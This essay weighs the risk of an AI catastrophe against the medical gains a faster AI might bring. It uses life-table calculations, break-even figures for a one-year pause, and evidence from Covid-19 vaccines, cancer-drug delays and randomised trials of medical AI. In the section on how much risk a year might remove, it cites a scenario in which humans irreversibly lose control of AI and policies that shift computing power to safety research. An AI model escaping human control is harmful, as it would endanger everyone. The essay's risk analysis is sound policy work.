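Americans reach Jones's 0.5% death rate at about age 53 and his 1% rate at about 62. In his model, halving the death rate lowers it for the rest of a person's life, but in reality the rise in death rates with age cancels the benefit within about eight years.

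### What halving the death rate would add

The chance of reaching a given age is the product of the chances of surviving each year up to it. If death rates were halved at every age, the share of people who reach that age would therefore become the square root of what it is now. At 2024 rates, 59% of Americans would reach 80, and halving those rates would raise the share to √0.59, or 77%.

Repeating this for every age and adding up the years gives a life expectancy of just under 87, a gain of nearly eight years. The gain would be somewhat larger in countries where more people die young.

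In Jones's example with a constant number of births and no discounting, the risk cutoff is 1 − L₀/L₁, as in Bostrom's basic formula, where L₀ and L₁ are life expectancy before and after the increase. The cutoff is 50% if life expectancy doubles, and 9% if it rises from 80 years to 88 or, as in the American table, from 79 to 87.

The 9% figure is an illustration. It assumes that the AI halves mortality at once for everyone, and that every year of life is equally valuable. It also describes a whole lifetime from birth, whereas people alive today have already lived part of theirs. The same method gives these results for Americans of different ages:

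| Age now | Average years left | Years left with half the mortality | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 9% |
| 20 | 59.7 | 67.3 | 11% |
| 40 | 41.0 | 48.0 | 15% |
| 65 | 19.7 | 25.2 | 22% |
| 80 | 9.4 | 13.4 | 30% |

Older people have a higher cutoff, as in Bostrom's calculations, even though here they gain fewer years. For someone who counts only existing people, the 40-year-old's cutoff of 15% is a better guide than 9%. A 3% discount rate lowers the 15% to about 8%.

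In the life table, a 10% cut in mortality at every age would add about 1.2 years to life expectancy at birth, which would justify a risk of about 1.5%. Jones's formula gives 5% for the same cut, while Murphy and Topel's estimate of its dollar value implies about 1%. The life-table result supports the lower end of that range.

### Why curing cancer or heart disease adds so little

Jones suggests that AI might cure cancer and heart disease. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky writes that curing cancer would raise life expectancy by only about three years and curing heart disease by about 4.5. He adds that curing all fatal diseases would raise it to about 90. These estimates come from work he and his colleagues did around 1990, so current figures would differ somewhat.

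The gains are small because most people who die of cancer or heart disease are old, and old people are also at high risk of dying from other causes. The average American aged 70 can expect to live another 16 years, and the average 75-year-old another 12.5. Suppose a cancer cure saved one person in five from dying of the disease, and each lived another 15 years before dying of something else. The average gain across the population would be three years, the same as Olshansky's estimate.

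The two gains add up to 7.5 years. Curing both diseases would add somewhat more, because a person saved from cancer could no longer die of heart disease instead. The combined gain is close to what halving every death rate would add, so Jones's assumption about mortality reasonably describes the two cures he mentions, but his doubling of life expectancy does not.

Adding three years to today's American life expectancy at birth justifies a risk of about 4%, and adding 4.5 years justifies about 5%. Even raising life expectancy to 90 justifies a risk of only 12%.

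Saving the young adds more years per person than saving the old, but few young people in rich countries die. At 2024 death rates, a child saved at age five gains 74.5 years on average. If nobody in the United States died before 50, life expectancy would rise by only three years, to 82. Much of the twentieth century's gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, and rich countries can't repeat that gain.

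### Whether life expectancy is nearing a limit

In 1990, Olshansky and his colleagues predicted that life expectancy would level off at around 85 years, 88 for women and 82 for men. They expected this once 95% of people survived past 65 and 80% of deaths fell between 65 and 95. The United States has not reached either mark. At 2024 death rates, 84% of people would survive to 65 and 74% would die between 65 and 95.

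Olshansky and colleagues tested the prediction in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century* (2024), which studied the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations has risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Olshansky concludes that medicine is producing smaller gains in life expectancy even as it advances quickly, and that ageing itself is now the main obstacle to longer lives.

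Forecasts by birth year support the same conclusion. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* describes a study of people born between 1939 and 2000. Their life expectancy is rising 37% to 52% more slowly than that of earlier generations, depending on the forecasting method, and no group born in a single year is expected to live to 100 on average. Before the slowdown, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year, according to HealthDay's *Pace of improvement in life expectancy has declined*.

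But the slowdown in that study is weak evidence of a biological limit. HealthDay attributes more than half of the slowdown to death rates under age five and more than two-thirds to death rates under 20. Gains would slow once most children survived, even if medicine kept making steady progress against the diseases of old age.

Other demographers dispute that progress has ended. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) examined 450 regions in 13 Western European countries between 1992 and 2019. Average gains in life expectancy slowed from about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women in the 1990s to 55 and 35 days by 2018–2019. But much of the slowdown came from regions that were already behind, and it was closely linked to deaths between ages 55 and 74, which rose in large parts of Germany and France. This pattern is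 evidence against a limit set by ageing, which should have slowed gains most in the longest-lived regions.

This is the annual rise in life expectancy, in days, for three groups of regions:

| Group | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest life expectancy each year | 64 | 96 | 56 | 48 |
| Top tenth of regions | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| Bottom tenth of regions | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

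Bonnet and colleagues describe gains in the leading regions as remarkably stable. That is fair for the record holders, but women's gains in the top tenth of regions fell by about a quarter. The results show that lives can still lengthen beyond today's national averages, but are less convincing evidence that the pace can continue indefinitely.

The two sides disagree over years of added life rather than centuries. At the pace of the record regions in the 2010s, life expectancy would take about 30 years to rise by eight years for men, and about 60 for women. In earlier work that was the best-known case against a limit, James Oeppen and James Vaupel found that women's life expectancy in the leading country had risen by three months a year for 160 years. Even at that pace, doubling today's American life expectancy would take more than 300 years.

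Ordinary medical progress might therefore achieve the equivalent of halving mortality within a few decades, which would lower the cutoff for AI to below 9%. If Olshansky is right that ordinary progress is slowing, more of the gain would depend on a new approach.

### What a doubled lifespan would require

Each halving of mortality adds about eight years to life expectancy, so large gains require enormous cuts in death rates. A US life expectancy of 100 would require death rates about 85% lower at every age. A life expectancy of 158, double today's figure, would require rates roughly a thousand times lower, if the Gompertz pattern continues at ages that almost nobody now reaches. Slowing the rise in risk with age would, in theory, be a much easier way to reach that figure.

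If ageing ran at half speed after 30, a 70-year-old would have the death rate of today's 50-year-old, and the risk of death would double about every 16 years instead of every eight. The average 30-year-old would live to about 115, compared with 80 today. The cutoff for that person would be 41%, far above the 9% to 15% for halving mortality in people aged 40 or under. The size of the benefit therefore depends on whether AI would treat the diseases of old age or ageing itself.

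If ageing stopped altogether, a person's risk of death would stay where it was on the day of treatment. Jones's assumption of constant mortality would then be correct, and the years left would depend heavily on the person's age:

| Age when ageing stops | Yearly risk from then on | Average years left today | Years left if ageing stops | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 60 | 1,400 | 96% |
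| 50 | 0.39% | 32 | 256 | 87% |
| 65 | 1.27% | 20 | 78 | 75% |
| 80 | 4.62% | 9 | 21 | 56% |

Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years is for a 20-year-old. Older people would have it too only if medicine reversed ageing and returned their bodies to the condition of young adults. Stopping ageing without reversing it would give a 65-year-old 78 more years, which is a very large gain but far less than 1,400.

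In *Escape Velocity*, the longevity advocate Aubrey de Grey (2004) criticised experts who thought that medicine could lengthen lives by only about 30%. An increase of that size would raise American life expectancy to about 103 and justify a risk of 23%. De Grey argued that modest success often leads to advances well beyond what anyone expected. His argument is a reason not to treat 30% as a firm ceiling, but it doesn't show that larger gains are likely.

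Olshansky's forecasts assume that people will keep ageing as they do now. He says in Gizmodo's *Will our average life expectancy ever reach 100* that no country's life expectancy can reach 100 this century. But he calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and thinks treatments that slow ageing could break through it. Past death rates can't show whether he is right about such treatments, because nobody had them when those deaths occurred.

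### The evidence that medicine can slow ageing

The strongest evidence that lives could lengthen comes from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay that argues for efforts to lengthen human life, recounts that silencing a single gene in a worm nearly doubled its lifespan. It also describes research on clearing out senescent cells, which have stopped working properly and release substances that inflame the cells around them. Another line of research, epigenetic reprogramming, uses the technology behind cloning to try to make old cells behave like young ones.

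Olshansky regards such research as proof that ageing can be modified. He also told Scientific American, for its 2024 article *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, that efforts to slow ageing had not yet succeeded. Both can be true because a treatment that works in a short-lived animal may do little in people, who already live far longer. As of 2026, no trial has shown that any treatment slows human ageing enough to lengthen lives.

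Human evidence is lacking partly because a trial can take many years to show that a drug slows ageing. Suppose a trial gave 10,000 people aged 65 a hypothetical drug that halved their speed of ageing from then on, and gave another 10,000 a placebo. At 2024 death rates, about 720 people in the placebo group would die within five years, compared with about 660 in the treated group. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. After ten years the totals would be about 1,670 and 1,390, and the benefit would be clear.

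Even a drug far better than anything now available could therefore go unrecognised for years if researchers looked only at deaths. *Tragedy and delight* points out that slower ageing would also make age-related illness less common at any given age, so researchers could look for that earlier. But less illness over five years would not show that people would live to 115, and a change in a blood test would be even weaker evidence unless researchers already knew that it predicted longer life.

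## Counting the lives lost to a year of delay

A pause in AI development could make people wait longer for new treatments, however long those treatments take to prove effective. Supporters of faster AI often estimate that 150,000 or more lives are lost for each day of delay. The journalist Kelsey Piper discusses this loss of life in *The costs of caution* (2023), an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence that considers an objection to calls for a moratorium on AI.

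Piper writes that about 150,000 people die every day and that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of these deaths. AI could add the equivalent of hundreds of millions of top biomedical researchers to the tens of thousands now at work. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should therefore think it might come within years of AI that can do the research humans do. Piper's grandparents are in their nineties, and she thinks faster AI may be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still favours slowing AI development because she considers the risk of an irreversible catastrophe too high.

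### What a delay costs

The daily death toll equals the cost of a day's delay only if AI would eventually prevent every death. Suppose instead that AI would eventually prevent 30 million deaths a year, and that medicine would take a few years to get there. A one-year pause moves the whole path back by a year:

| Year | Deaths prevented without a pause (millions) | Deaths prevented with a one-year pause (millions) | Lives lost to the pause (millions) |
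|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In the example, the pause results in 30 million additional deaths, the number that AI would eventually prevent each year. None of these deaths occur in year 1, because AI would not have saved anyone by then even without the pause. They occur later, until medicine catches up with where it would have been.

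If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the world's 62 million yearly deaths, a year's delay would mean 6.2 million more deaths, or about 17,000 for each day of delay. That is a ninth of the figure Piper cites.

### The break-even cut in risk

A delay can also save lives if developers use the time to make AI safer. For people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if the expected number of lives saved by lowering the risk of catastrophe exceeds the number lost because cures arrive later.

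The case for speed is strongest if AI would end all deaths. With 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, a year's delay lowers the average living person's chance of surviving until then by 0.76 percentage points. Someone killed by AI loses the same long future, so the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

If AI does less for medicine, people who miss a cure lose fewer years than people who die in a catastrophe. The break-even cut in risk is then

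Δ = m × f × a/L

where m is the world's yearly death rate, f is the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent, a is the number of years lost by each person who misses a cure, and L is the number of years the average living person would lose in a catastrophe. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, each costing 10 years of life against 40 for the average living person, the break-even is 0.76 × 0.1 × 10/40, or about 0.02 percentage points. In years of life, the delay costs 62 million, and extinction would cost 328 billion.

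The number of years gained from a prevented death varies widely. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that COVID-19 vaccines saved 2.5 million lives and 15 million years of life from 2020 to 2024, or six years per life saved. Childhood vaccines add far more years per life saved, because they save people with most of their lives ahead of them. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* puts the average gain at 58 years for each of the 154 million deaths that vaccination programmes have prevented since 1974.

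| Deaths AI would eventually prevent | Years lost by each person who misses a cure | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | As many as in a catastrophe | 0.76 |
| Half | 15 | 0.14 |
| A tenth | 58, as with childhood vaccines | 0.11 |
| A tenth | 10 | 0.02 |
| A tenth | 6, as with Covid-19 vaccines | 0.01 |

In Jones's model, the break-even for halved mortality was about 0.5 points. The figure here for half of all deaths is much lower, mainly because most people who die are old and have fewer years to gain.

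### Which assumptions matter most

The medical assumptions have by far the largest effect. Changing them alone moves the break-even from 0.76 points to 0.02. The choice of death toll hardly matters, since using 150,000 deaths a day instead of 170,000 lowers the 0.76 only to 0.67.

The formula also assumes a small starting risk. If AI would end all deaths but has a 50% chance of killing everyone, each person who dies during the delay would have had a 50% chance of dying in the catastrophe anyway, and the break-even falls to 0.38 points.

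In Bostrom's calculations, age makes a much bigger difference to individuals. If AI would end all deaths but carries a 20% risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile for a 90-year-old American only if it cut that risk to about 7%, while a cut of less than 0.1 percentage points would be enough for a 20-year-old. Piper's grandparents therefore have a strong personal interest in speed, even if a delay would be better for most people.

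The calculation leaves out other benefits AI might bring, such as higher incomes, which would add to the losses from delay. It also leaves out future generations. As Bostrom argued in 2003, counting them makes even a tiny lasting reduction in extinction risk worth a very long delay.

The formula also leaves out the extra year that everyone lives before facing the danger. This omission hardly matters if AI would let people live for centuries, but it matters a great deal if the medical gains are modest. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of deaths and give each person saved 10 more years. A year's delay would then shorten the average living person's life by less than three days, while postponing a 10% risk of death by a year would lengthen it by about 36 days. In this case, the delay would be worthwhile for people now alive even if nobody used it to make AI safer.

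### How much risk a year might remove

The break-even is useful only alongside an estimate of how much safer a year's work would make AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that each extra year of research on aligning AI with human goals might lower existential risk by about 1%. If that means one percentage point, it is slightly above the break-even for an AI that ends all deaths and about fifty times the break-even for the modest case. The 1% figure is a guess, however, and the paper adds that getting advanced AI sooner might lower the total risk if other new technologies are more dangerous than AI.

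A recent economic model gives a much larger reduction in risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan then considers a policy under which a developer puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming normal progress, and each stage of development may arrive up to a year late. This policy lowers the risk to 8%, even when safety research is less productive than the scenario assumes.

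A cut of 67 points would be worth far more than a year of medical progress on any of the assumptions above. However, that estimate depends on judgments about the danger and about how quickly safety research works, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how quickly it works. Losing control of AI would also not necessarily kill everyone. The result is better evidence that the value of a delay depends on how researchers use it than that a year would remove most of the risk.

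A pause could also achieve nothing. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a one-year pause in all science means humanity faces the same dangerous period a year later. Gan explains that slowing down without stopping can even add danger, because people spend more months using models that may already be unsafe.

The best delay also depends on how fast safety improves. Suppose a 10% risk falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year. Someone who expects AI to end all deaths should wait about three years, until the risk is roughly 7%. Someone who expects it to prevent a tenth of deaths, adding 10 years of life for each, should wait nearly 40 years, until the risk is below 0.2%. People who agree about the danger can disagree by decades about the best delay because they expect different medical benefits from AI.

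Slow safety progress can favour launching AI sooner. If research removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the first year would cut a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points, too little to justify the delay for someone who expects AI to end all deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports the same pattern in its more detailed models, where very slow progress favours an early launch. Very fast progress does too, because it makes a long wait unnecessary.

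### What a year without Covid-19 vaccines would have cost

The break-even calculation assumes that medical discoveries automatically save lives. The Covid-19 vaccines are a good test of this assumption because researchers have estimated both how many lives the vaccines saved and how many were lost to slow supply.

In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) modelled infections in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They compared the year from 8 December 2020 with the same year without vaccines, which is close to estimating how many more people would have died if vaccines had come a year later. They estimate that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths based on official counts of Covid-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on the rise in deaths from all causes.

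Ioannidis and colleagues' figure of 2.5 million (range 1.4 million to 4 million) is about an eighth of the higher estimate, although it covers a longer period. Watson and colleagues assume that people and governments would not have become more cautious as deaths rose, which probably makes their figures too high for a real year without vaccines. Estimates of lives lost to a delay in future AI should have very wide margins, since experts differ this much about a vaccine that billions of people have already taken.

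Even the highest figure implies a small break-even extinction risk. At six years of life lost per death, 19.8 million deaths cost 119 million years, equivalent to an extinction risk of about 0.04 percentage points. Ioannidis and colleagues' estimate of 15 million years is equivalent to about 0.005 points. A year without the vaccines would have been a disaster, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is a larger expected loss of life-years for people alive today.

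The vaccines also show that people can die after a discovery because it reaches them too slowly. By December 2021, 69% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with less than 4% in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccination prevented 66 deaths per 10,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than three in low-income ones. Older populations in rich countries explain part of the gap in deaths prevented. If every country had reached the World Health Organization's target of 40% coverage by the end of 2021, vaccination would have prevented more than twice as many deaths in low-income countries.

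Sharing the same doses more equally would have saved many of these lives. Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* that full sharing would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Deaths in low-income countries would have fallen by 39%, but deaths in high-income countries would have risen by 22% unless those countries kept restrictions in place for longer. Most of the benefit would have been lost if rich countries had shared doses only after vaccinating everyone over 40, because by then the virus would have spread widely elsewhere.

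*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* separates the effect of timing from the effect of supply in 20 poorer countries. Receiving the same number of doses as early as rich countries did would have prevented 6% to 50% of deaths, depending on the country. Vaccinating people at the daily rates of rich countries would have prevented 54% to 94%. Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole (2023), in *Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access*, found that redistributing the available doses would not have stopped the pandemic. Stopping it would have required vaccinating about a third more people, even with equal distribution.

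One commenter on Piper's essay points out that designing the vaccine took very little time compared with testing, making and distributing it. Another replies that 100 million highly capable AI workers could have planned production, trained staff and guided them in real time. This might well have increased supply, but it would have done less to stop rich countries from buying the first doses, which was a political choice.

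### Cancer drugs that arrived late

Cancer drugs give a better idea of the harm delay does outside an emergency. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* (Stewart et al., 2018) examined 27 trials in which a new treatment lengthened patients' lives. The typical gain was 0.31 years, or just under four months. Multiplying each gain by the number of people worldwide who die of that cancer each year gives a typical loss of 79,920 years of life for every year a drug is delayed.

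Together, the 27 examples come to about 2.5 million years of life lost for each year of delay, equivalent to an extinction risk of less than 0.001 percentage points. The true loss is probably smaller, because several of the drugs treat the same patients and the calculation assumes that everyone who could benefit gets the drug. In Ontario, where the government pays for such treatment, only 24% of patients with advanced cases of the most common type of lung cancer receive it.

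The drugs took 12 years on average from patent or discovery to approval, and Stewart and colleagues conclude that laboratory and clinical testing took up most of that time. Regulatory review accounted for less of the delay. In 18 of the 27 cases, the US regulator approved the drug before researchers had published the results of the final trial. AI that found drugs faster but left testing unchanged would shorten only part of the wait.

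Patients can also wait years for a drug after it is approved. *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs* (Uyl-de Groot, Heine et al., 2020) followed 12 drugs in 28 European countries. European approval came an average of 242 days after US approval. The average time from European approval to first sales then ranged from 17 days in Germany to 1,187 days in the slowest country.

For two of the drugs, Uyl-de Groot and colleagues compared the harm from late approval with the harm from slow uptake afterwards. Patients lost fewer than 8,700 years of life to the slower European approval. In the first year after approval, about 67,000 patients who could have benefited did not get the drugs, and together they lost another 21,600 years. *Impact of Market Access Delays on Time to Patient Access* finds similar losses for five newer cancer drugs while health systems decide whether to pay for them.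 The average loss per drug was 468 years of life in England and 5,774 in France.

*Clinical and economic impact of the availability of innovative therapies* estimates that men in five Latin American countries lost 114,477 years of life because regulators approved new lung cancer treatments late.

Supporters of faster AI could point to drug regulation to argue that rules meant to protect people sometimes cause more deaths than they prevent. The opinion article *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* makes this case using a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He found that a 1962 US law requiring proof that drugs work had slowed the arrival of new treatments without measurably improving safety. The article also argues that regulators should accept much weaker evidence for drugs against pancreatic cancer, because patients who are already dying lose little by trying one that fails.

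The comparison with AI is imperfect. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, which usually harms only the patients who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would be irreversible and would kill healthy people as well as dying ones. The drug studies also start from treatments that turned out to work, but nobody yet knows which medical advances AI would produce.

### Deaths that existing treatments could prevent

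Piper writes that scientific and economic progress could also help families who lose young children, although many of these deaths are already preventable. Another commenter on her essay asks why AI would change this, given that people often die of curable diseases because they can't pay for the cure.

In the modest case, AI prevents a tenth of deaths and each person saved gains 10 years. A one-year delay would then lose about as many years of life as preventing 1.1 million child deaths would save, at 58 years per child. That is less than a quarter of the 4.67 million deaths of children under five in 2023, so better delivery of existing treatments could make up for the years of life lost to a pause. The pause would still lose those years, though, because a society could improve delivery and develop AI quickly at the same time.

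Advanced AI might also help with delivery by making medicines cheaper or poor countries richer. If it did, some of these child deaths would count among the lives lost to delay, and they would add a lot to the total years of life lost because each child loses so many. If AI's benefits mostly reached older people in rich countries, the years lost per death would be closer to the Covid-19 figure.

### How far a pause would set medicine back

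The calculations so far assume that pausing AI for a year delays medicine by a year. Slow trials and approvals, a common reason to doubt this, don't shorten the delay if they take the same time whenever a discovery is made. A commenter on Piper's essay imagines AI that arrives in 2035 and brings a cancer cure to patients by 2040. If the AI arrived in 2036 and the later steps took just as long, the cure would reach patients in 2041.

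If treatments are already queuing to be tested, a one-year pause in finding new ones would delay medicine as a whole by less than a year. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new treatments a year and 300 are already waiting. The pause would leave hospitals just as busy, but more people would still die if the missing treatments were good enough to go to the front of the queue.

Existing AI models could have a similar effect. Researchers and hospitals do not yet fully use these models, and they could keep finding new uses while developers paused work on stronger ones. If existing models can deliver half of AI's eventual medical gains on the same schedule, a year's pause delays only the other half. The break-even then falls from 0.76 points to 0.38 for an AI that ends all deaths, and from about 0.02 to 0.01 in the modest case.

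This argument is weakest for the largest medical gains. Piper's hopes depend on AI that can do the work of human scientists, and weaker models may never achieve the same results, however well people use them. In that case, a pause would delay the most valuable advances by close to a year, even if it didn't affect everyday medical uses of AI.

The number of lives lost also depends on the type of pause. One option from the AI Futures Project would stop work on more capable models and devote all of a company's computing power to serving customers, so medical researchers could use existing models more than before. Under the policy that lowers the risk to 8% in Gan's scenario, customers would get no service while the developer did its initial safety research, and they would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Medical research that depended on that company's models could fall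 behind during that time, even where existing models were sufficient.

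## What clinical trials of medical AI have shown

How much patients would lose in a pause depends partly on how much existing AI helps them. Randomised trials give the best evidence, because chance decides which patients or doctors get the AI system. Few of these trials measure deaths. The cardiologist Eric Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 trials published by April 2024 had deaths as its main measure.

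### Trials that counted deaths

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. An AI system used each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. For a randomly chosen group, it sent the doctors a report and warned them about high-risk patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of this group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients.

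The risk of death fell by 17%, with a margin of error from 1% to 30%. Most of the benefit went to patients with high-risk ECGs, who received more intensive care and whose risk fell by 31%. The researchers don't fully understand how the alerts saved lives. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* notes that several of them also declared a financial interest in the system. Even if the result held in every hospital, the reduction would be much smaller than in Jones's model, where AI halves everyone's mortality for life.

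*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger effect in four hospitals in the United States. CONCERN looks for signs in nurses' records that they are watching a patient more closely than usual, which often happens before blood pressure or other measurements change. It then shows the care team a green, yellow or red score. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the scores or to continue as usual. There were 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays with the scores and 265 in 27,869 without them. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated that the scores reduced the risk of death by 36%.

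These totals count a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so they exclude patients who died in intensive care after an unplanned transfer. These transfers were 25% more common with CONCERN, and some of the apparent reduction in deaths may reflect deaths that happened after a transfer. Earlier transfers could also be how the system saves lives, but the death counts can't distinguish between the two explanations. The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

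Another ECG system helped doctors find more patients whose hearts pump out too little blood with each beat, but it did not lower the death rate. In a trial of 13,631 patients in Taiwan, doctors who had the system diagnosed this condition at 1.5 times the usual rate. But 4.3% of their patients died, compared with 4.5% in the control group, and *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports no difference in risk.

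A trial in stroke care had a more encouraging result. Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, studied 21,603 patients in 77 Chinese hospitals, about half of which used an AI system to guide treatment. Over three months, patients in the hospitals using the system had a 26% lower risk of another stroke, a heart attack or death from vascular disease. Because the measure combines these events, it doesn't show how many lives the system saved.

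Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, reviewed 31 randomised trials, including the ECG and stroke trials. AI improved the main measure in 22 of them, but only three of those 22 used death, a new vascular event or the return of disease as that measure. The reviewers judged seven trials to be at low risk of bias.

By far the largest trial in the review covered 1.55 million patients in the United Kingdom. Researchers gave some medical practices AI stethoscopes and trained their staff to use them, but those practices didn't record more new cases of heart failure than the others. The trial tested the effect of supplying the stethoscopes to whole practices, so the stethoscopes could still help patients examined with them.

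*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) covers nine studies of AI systems that advised doctors during general medical care. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of those weren't randomised. In one of the non-randomised studies, nurses working remotely checked AI warnings for 19 US hospitals, and deaths within 30 days of a warning were 16% lower than in hospitals without the system. Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends as much on who receives an alert and what they do about it as on the AI's accuracy.

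### What the Swedish mammography trial found

Most trials measure an earlier step in care, such as whether AI helps doctors detect disease. The largest in cancer screening is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening in 2021 and 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that in the AI group, AI scored each scan from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10.

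Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This gain in efficiency could matter a great deal where radiologists are scarce.

The final results cover interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening wasn't substantially worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

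Each group had about 53,000 women. Screening found roughly 74 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 33 fewer at the most favourable end of the margin of error. Most of the extra cancers therefore wouldn't have been found in the following two years. Some would have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm.

### Why finding more disease may not save lives

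Doctors call it overdiagnosis when they diagnose a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. Treating such a cancer exposes the patient to side effects without lengthening her life. Finding a dangerous cancer sooner doesn't always help either. Suppose a woman would die at 70 from a cancer that doctors find at 66. If screening finds it at 63 but treatment works no better, she still dies at 70, although she lives seven years after her diagnosis instead of four.

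The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper argues that MASAI's extra cancers probably matter, because most were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That is a good reason to expect some benefit. But small invasive cancers can grow slowly, so only a longer study that counts deaths could show how large the benefit is.

Colonoscopy raises the same problem. In randomised trials, AI that highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel helps doctors find more adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that the improvement is greatest for very small growths. Doctors using AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, a type whose removal may do nothing to prevent cancer.

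*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that earlier research linked finding more adenomas to a lower risk of later bowel cancer and death. It adds that studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on whether AI improves detection as much as the trials suggest. The link may also be weaker for the tiny growths that AI is best at finding. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* says that researchers haven't yet confirmed that AI-assisted detection reduces deaths.

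Some intermediate measures, such as time to treatment, are more closely linked to survival. In a trial of 43,234 patients in Taiwan, AI-read ECGs cut the typical time between a heart-attack patient's arrival and the reopening of the blocked artery from 96 minutes to 82. In a smaller US trial reviewed by Taj and colleagues, an AI warning sent to pharmacists cut the wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3 for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both conditions can kill within hours, and doctors already have effective treatments for them.

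### When doctors come to rely on AI

Doctors may lose some of their skill once AI helps them regularly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced an AI system and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

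If the loss of skill is real, the overall effect depends on how often doctors have AI available. Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 34%, but the rate without it falls to 22.4%. A clinic would then have to use AI in just over half of its colonoscopies to match its original rate. Most trials are too short to reveal this kind of harm, because the doctors in them learned their skills without AI.

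### Drugs found or designed with AI

Alerts and scans can only help doctors make better use of existing treatments. Halving mortality would probably require new treatments. Researchers can use AI to choose a drug's target (the molecule it acts on), design the drug, or predict how it will behave.

The best-known example is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal disease that scars the lungs. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that rentosertib was the first drug with both an AI-selected target and an AI-designed molecule to complete a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients.

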